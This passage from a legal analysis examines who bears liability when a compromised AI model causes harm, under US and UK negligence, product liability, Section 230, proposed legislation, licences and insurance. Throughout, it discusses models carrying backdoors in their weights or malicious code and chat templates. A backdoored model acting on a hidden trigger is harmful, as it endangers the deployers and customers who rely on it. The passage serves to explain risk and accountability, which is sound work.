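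Scanning a model file takes seconds, and several scanners are free. NIST and several countries' cyber security agencies recommend scanning. Their guidance is voluntary, but a claimant could use it as evidence of what a reasonable company does. A small deployer would have a better excuse for skipping a $500 expert review than for skipping a scan, because the review could easily cost more than the harm it was likely to prevent.

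The claimant must also prove that the missing check would have prevented the harm. This is easiest to prove for malicious code in a pickle file, since several scanners catch nearly all the known examples. An ordinary scan would probably have missed the malicious chat templates that Malspark found, so a claimant harmed by one would have to argue that the deployer should have compared the template with the original developer's. A claimant harmed by a backdoor in the weights would need an expert to show that a test available at the time would have found it.

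A deployer that saw an "unsafe" label and used the model anyway is in a worse position, because it could not claim that it had no warning. Most of these labels are false alarms, but investigating one may take only minutes.

The deployer may also argue that the attacker's crime caused the harm. American courts often reject this argument if the crime was foreseeable, especially if the precaution was meant to prevent such crimes. After several years of published attacks on model hubs, a company would struggle to claim that malicious models were unforeseeable.

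### Can victims recover purely financial losses?

In most US states, the economic loss rule bars negligence claims for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. Courts adopted the rule partly because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money, and partly because they expect businesses to divide such risks by contract.

The rule matters here because most confirmed attacks tried to steal passwords or take over computers. A malicious model that ruins a machine causes a loss of property, but if it copies a password and a thief uses it to empty the company's bank account, the loss may be purely financial. If nobody has used the stolen password, the victim may not be able to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury.

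Some courts make exceptions for stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees of a medical centre to sue it for negligence after thieves stole their personal data and filed false tax returns. The court held that an employer that collects such data on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. Employees of a company that ran a malicious model could make the same argument in Pennsylvania, but courts in other states may not accept it.

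### Is a model a product?

American product liability appeals to victims because in many states they can win without proving carelessness. The traditional view is that it covers only tangible goods, and that software is a service. A federal court in Florida departed from that view on 21 May 2025, when it refused to dismiss a mother's product liability claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot.

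The court treated the chatbot app as a product because the complaint blamed defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) note in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the ruling does not extend to the ideas or expression in a chatbot's answers. The ruling was an early decision by a trial court, so other courts are free to disagree. In consolidated California lawsuits, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. If the courts accept that description, it could defeat the product claims.

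The reasoning in *Garcia* applies well to a backdoor that turns on a heater, because the harm comes from how the product works. It is harder to apply when a backdoor makes a model give bad advice, since the harm then comes from what the model writes.

Product law also distinguishes a bad design from a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's own design. The maker can be liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. A model tampered with before release arguably has a manufacturing defect, since the developer never meant it to contain a backdoor. If the tampering happened after release, the developer can argue that the model was sound when it left the developer's control.

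Strict liability normally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products commercially, so a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model is unlikely to face it.

A buyer may also have a claim for breach of warranty, meaning a promise about quality. Under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, a merchant who sells goods automatically promises that they are fit for ordinary use. Here too, software may not count as goods, and a free download may not be a sale. The seller can cancel the automatic promise by selling "as is". A specific written promise is more useful to the buyer. If a vendor states that it has scanned every model in its product and it has not, the buyer only has to prove the statement and the breach.

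### How far does Section 230 protect a hub?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main obstacle to suing an American hub. It forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Section 230 has no general condition like the one in European law, which ends a hub's exemption once the hub knows about illegal content and fails to act.

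The most relevant case concerns Toast Plus, a fake app in Apple's App Store that stole cryptocurrency. The two plaintiffs lost about $5,000 and $500,000, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Protect Apple’s App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft*. In *Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 blocked their negligence claim. The plaintiffs blamed Apple for approving the app and failing to monitor or remove it, all of which the court regarded as a publisher's decisions.

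A victim who argued that Hugging Face should have scanned or removed a malicious model would face the same problem. The decision is not binding precedent, but it applied well-established rules. The court readily treated a malicious program as "information", and model files would probably count as information too.

The court held, however, that Section 230 did not protect Apple's alleged statements that the App Store was safe, because Apple had written them itself. The plaintiffs had not explained why the statements would mislead a reasonable consumer or how they had relied on them, so the court let them amend this claim.

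A hub that labels a model "Safe" takes a legal risk that it would avoid by hosting the model without comment. Hugging Face has given that label to files that none of its scanners could read. A victim would still have to show that the label was the hub's own statement and that they relied on it. Someone whose program downloaded the model automatically probably never saw the label. Hubs can keep scanning and reduce this risk by stating exactly what each scanner checked.

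Claimants have several other ways to argue that Section 230 does not apply:

- **A failure to warn.** In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a networking site that allegedly knew from an outside source that two men were using it to find victims. Her claim was about a warning, not about anything the site had published. If a researcher told a hub that a model was malicious, people who had already downloaded it could argue that the hub should have warned them.
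- **The hub's own software.** Hugging Face wrote the Diffusers library, so the flaws that let custom code run without permission are not somebody else's information. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a similar case in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the company that made a tip-line tool for police.
- **The design of the platform.** In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim that Instagram's design causes addiction in young people, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). A victim of the fake Privacy Filter might attack the design of a trending list that fake accounts could manipulate.
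- **Poor security.** If attackers broke into a hub and replaced a model, a victim could blame the break-in instead of the decision to host. In *Diep*, the Ninth Circuit left open whether a duty to maintain reasonable security always amounts to a duty to monitor other people's content.

Of the four arguments, the one about the hub's own software is the strongest for compromised models, and the one about design is the weakest. The design argument is weak because courts ask whether the harm came from the feature or the content, and a trending list does no harm unless it includes a malicious model.

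Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a lawsuit early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start of a case therefore usually has to keep litigating before it can appeal, and a small hub could run out of money before it won. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the judges ignored an earlier ruling by the full court that Section 230 also protects websites from costly legal battles.

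Congress might repeal Section 230, though this looks unlikely. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to do so in December 2025, but members of the Senate commerce committee seemed sceptical of full repeal in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026).

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims, so a hub may be easier to sue over a copied photograph than over a program that steals passwords. In July 2026, a photography company sued Hugging Face over a dataset that contained its pictures of cars, according to *Hugging Face open source AI platform dragged into AI copyright wars* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

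The table summarises the position of an American victim.

| Defendant | What the victim would try to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious publisher | It planted the code or backdoor deliberately | Finding it and collecting the money |
| Honest publisher | It failed to protect its account, training data or files | Showing that better protection would have stopped the attack |
| Hub | It made a false safety claim, failed to warn or wrote faulty software | Section 230 |
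| Deployer | It skipped a reasonable check or gave the model too much access | Proving that the check would have worked; purely financial loss |

### What is changing in American law?

Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* in September 2025. The bill would settle the argument about whether AI is a product by making AI systems products under federal law. It defines an AI system broadly enough to include software and data systems.

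Under the US bill described in PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill suits cases where the developer released a faulty model. It may help victims less when the publisher is anonymous, because a deployer that built a backdoored model into its service unchanged might not count as having modified or misused it. The victim would then need to rely on state negligence law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

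Under a proposed federal bill on product liability for AI systems, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law if the lawsuit was filed afterwards, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. It had not moved beyond the Senate judiciary committee as of PolicySoup's latest status.

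Congress has passed very little AI law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

In September, senators were discussing a bill to make AI companies show that they take reasonable care to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign it. Hawley also announced a bill that autumn to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so this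 bill would probably not help a victim who could show only that a deployer had forgotten to run a scan.

At the hearing on Hawley's proposal, law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices could already be used to hold AI companies to account. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The commission could be useful against a vendor that falsely claimed to scan its models, because it can act even if no single customer has lost enough to sue.

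States have been more active, and 38 of them enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, by Leake & Andersson's count. One of the most relevant is California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Californian deployer could still argue that nobody could have found the backdoor.

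### Why does British strict liability stop at physical products?

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable when a defective product kills or injures someone or damages private property. It implemented the EU's old 1985 directive. The Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of new guidance.

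If Anna, the buyer of the heating controller in the European example, lived in Leeds, she could still claim for her burns and the damage to her living room, because the controller is a physical product and the model is part of it. The Act would probably not cover the cost of recovering her family photos. If the same model had reached her as an app on her phone, she probably could not claim under the Act at all.

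The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. The commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose". The commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026, which closes on 14 January 2027.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* describes its provisional proposals as similar to the new EU rules. Software and AI systems would count as products, however the supplier delivered them. Victims could claim for destroyed or corrupted data, and courts could presume a defect when the evidence was exceptionally hard to obtain. Online marketplaces could also be liable, though it is unclear whether a hub offering free downloads would count as one. The existing defences would remain, so a manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor.

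The commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a new law. Northern Ireland, however, is due to adopt the EU's new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so victims there may for some time have stronger rights than victims in England.

### How would a British court apply negligence?

Until the law changes, most British victims of a compromised model would have to rely on the law of negligence unless they had a contract. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on how English law applies to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it with help from a wider group of experts. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's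 earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

The taskforce considers the developer of a general-purpose model unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. A company that builds a tool for one task is more likely to be liable, because it knows who will rely on the tool and what harm an error could cause. Alibaba would therefore be less likely to be liable than a firm that turned its Qwen model into a tool for reading medical scans.

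A&O Shearman reports that professionals who use AI are likely to breach their duty if they don't investigate a system properly, especially one from an untested provider. An obvious example would be an accountant who downloaded an "uncensored" model from an unknown account and gave it clients' files.

Some organisations cannot pass on their duty. A hospital trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step. The trust would then have to ask the tool's developer to contribute to the compensation.

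The taskforce's statement is about harm that nobody intended, so attackers complicate the question of liability. According to Legal IT Insider, the developer and the professional using a model are generally not liable if an independent criminal misuses it. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* adds an exception for AI that was obviously dangerous.

That rule most naturally covers someone who uses a working model to commit a crime. A criminal who plants a backdoor changes the model itself, which the deployer then supplies to customers, so a court could reasonably treat the deployer like a manufacturer that failed to inspect a faulty part. But English courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime, so the outcome is uncertain.

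Developers who issue security updates may take on more responsibility. The taskforce relies partly on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers of cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners whose coins had allegedly been stolen. The developers had control over the software because they corrected its errors. A volunteer who maintains a popular model might decide it is safer to stop releasing corrections. A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being sued for *not* fixing a known problem will usually outweigh this worry. That argument is more convincing for a company than for an unpaid volunteer.

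A deployer's records could decide a case. If it kept no record of which model it ran, an English court might draw conclusions in the victim's favour, because the deployer caused the gap in the evidence. A deployer that saved the hashes and scan results could show what it checked and when.

English negligence law also generally excludes purely financial loss, unless the defendant took responsibility for protecting the claimant from it. British hubs have no equivalent of Section 230, but regulations from 2002 give them a hosting exemption much like the European one.

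### What do licences and terms of service exclude?

Contracts decide most disputes between businesses. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects model developers, hosting providers and business users to divide the risks of AI mainly by contract, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

A free model usually comes with almost no promises. Under Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, the work is provided "as is", and contributors are not liable for damage unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. Anyone who passes on the model may charge a fee for a warranty, but only on their own behalf. A deployer that wants a promise about Unsloth's file would therefore have to negotiate one with Unsloth, and it would not bind Alibaba.

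Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also requires users to indemnify Meta, which means covering its losses, if a third party sues over their use or distribution of the model. If a retailer's customer sued Meta over the retailer's Llama-based chatbot, Meta could claim its losses from the retailer. Courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when the company seeking payment was itself at fault.

Terms of service can limit a platform's liability too. In *Diep*, the Ninth Circuit said that Apple's terms might validly limit claims for breach of contract or warranty and some claims based on other people's wrongdoing. But Apple could not use its terms to avoid liability under California's and Maryland's consumer laws for its own false or misleading statements.

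The United Kingdom limits exclusions of liability more strictly than the United States. A business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. A producer cannot exclude its liability to victims under the Consumer Protection Act.

### How do caps, indemnities and insurance move a loss?

Suppose an American retailer pays $60,000 a year for help desk software that contains a backdoored model, and the model leaks customers' data. The retailer pays $800,000 to settle the customers' claims and $400,000 to investigate the leak and notify people, a total of $1.2 million.

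The retailer's contract limits the vendor's ordinary liability to one year's fees, which is a common type of cap. The retailer might also have negotiated an indemnity, under which the vendor pays up to $500,000 towards third parties' claims on top of the capped amount. It might also have cyber insurance that covers up to $1 million after the retailer has paid the first $50,000. The table assumes that the vendor is liable and that the policy covers every part of the loss. All the figures are invented.

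| What the retailer has | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | $60,000 | $0 | $1,140,000 |
| Cap and indemnity | $560,000 | $0 | $640,000 |
| Cap, indemnity and insurance | $560,000 | $590,000 | $50,000 |

The retailer should check whether an indemnity covers a compromised model. Many AI vendors offer indemnities against copyright claims, but these don't help when a model leaks data. The vendor must also be able to pay, and a start-up with $100,000 in the bank cannot cover a $500,000 loss.

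The vendor may have a similar problem. If it promised the retailer $500,000 but downloaded the model under Apache 2.0, it has nobody to recover the money from. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle". The vendor therefore has a strong financial reason to check models before building them into its software.

Insurance does not remove the loss either. An insurer that pays the retailer can usually take over its claim against the vendor, but the insurer gets no better rights than the retailer had, so the vendor's cap still applies. Some policies pay only for the policyholder's own costs, and others only for claims by outsiders. An insurer may also refuse to pay if the retailer wrongly stated in its application that it scanned all software. The retailer should therefore ask in writing whether the policy covers malicious code or a backdoor in a free model.

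None of these arrangements reduces what customers can claim from the retailer, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The customers did not agree to the vendor's $60,000 cap, so they can sue the vendor for the full amount if negligence or product law gives them a claim. They might need to sue the vendor if the retailer went bankrupt before paying. The economic loss rule could still block that claim, since a leak of personal data often causes no physical injury or property damage.
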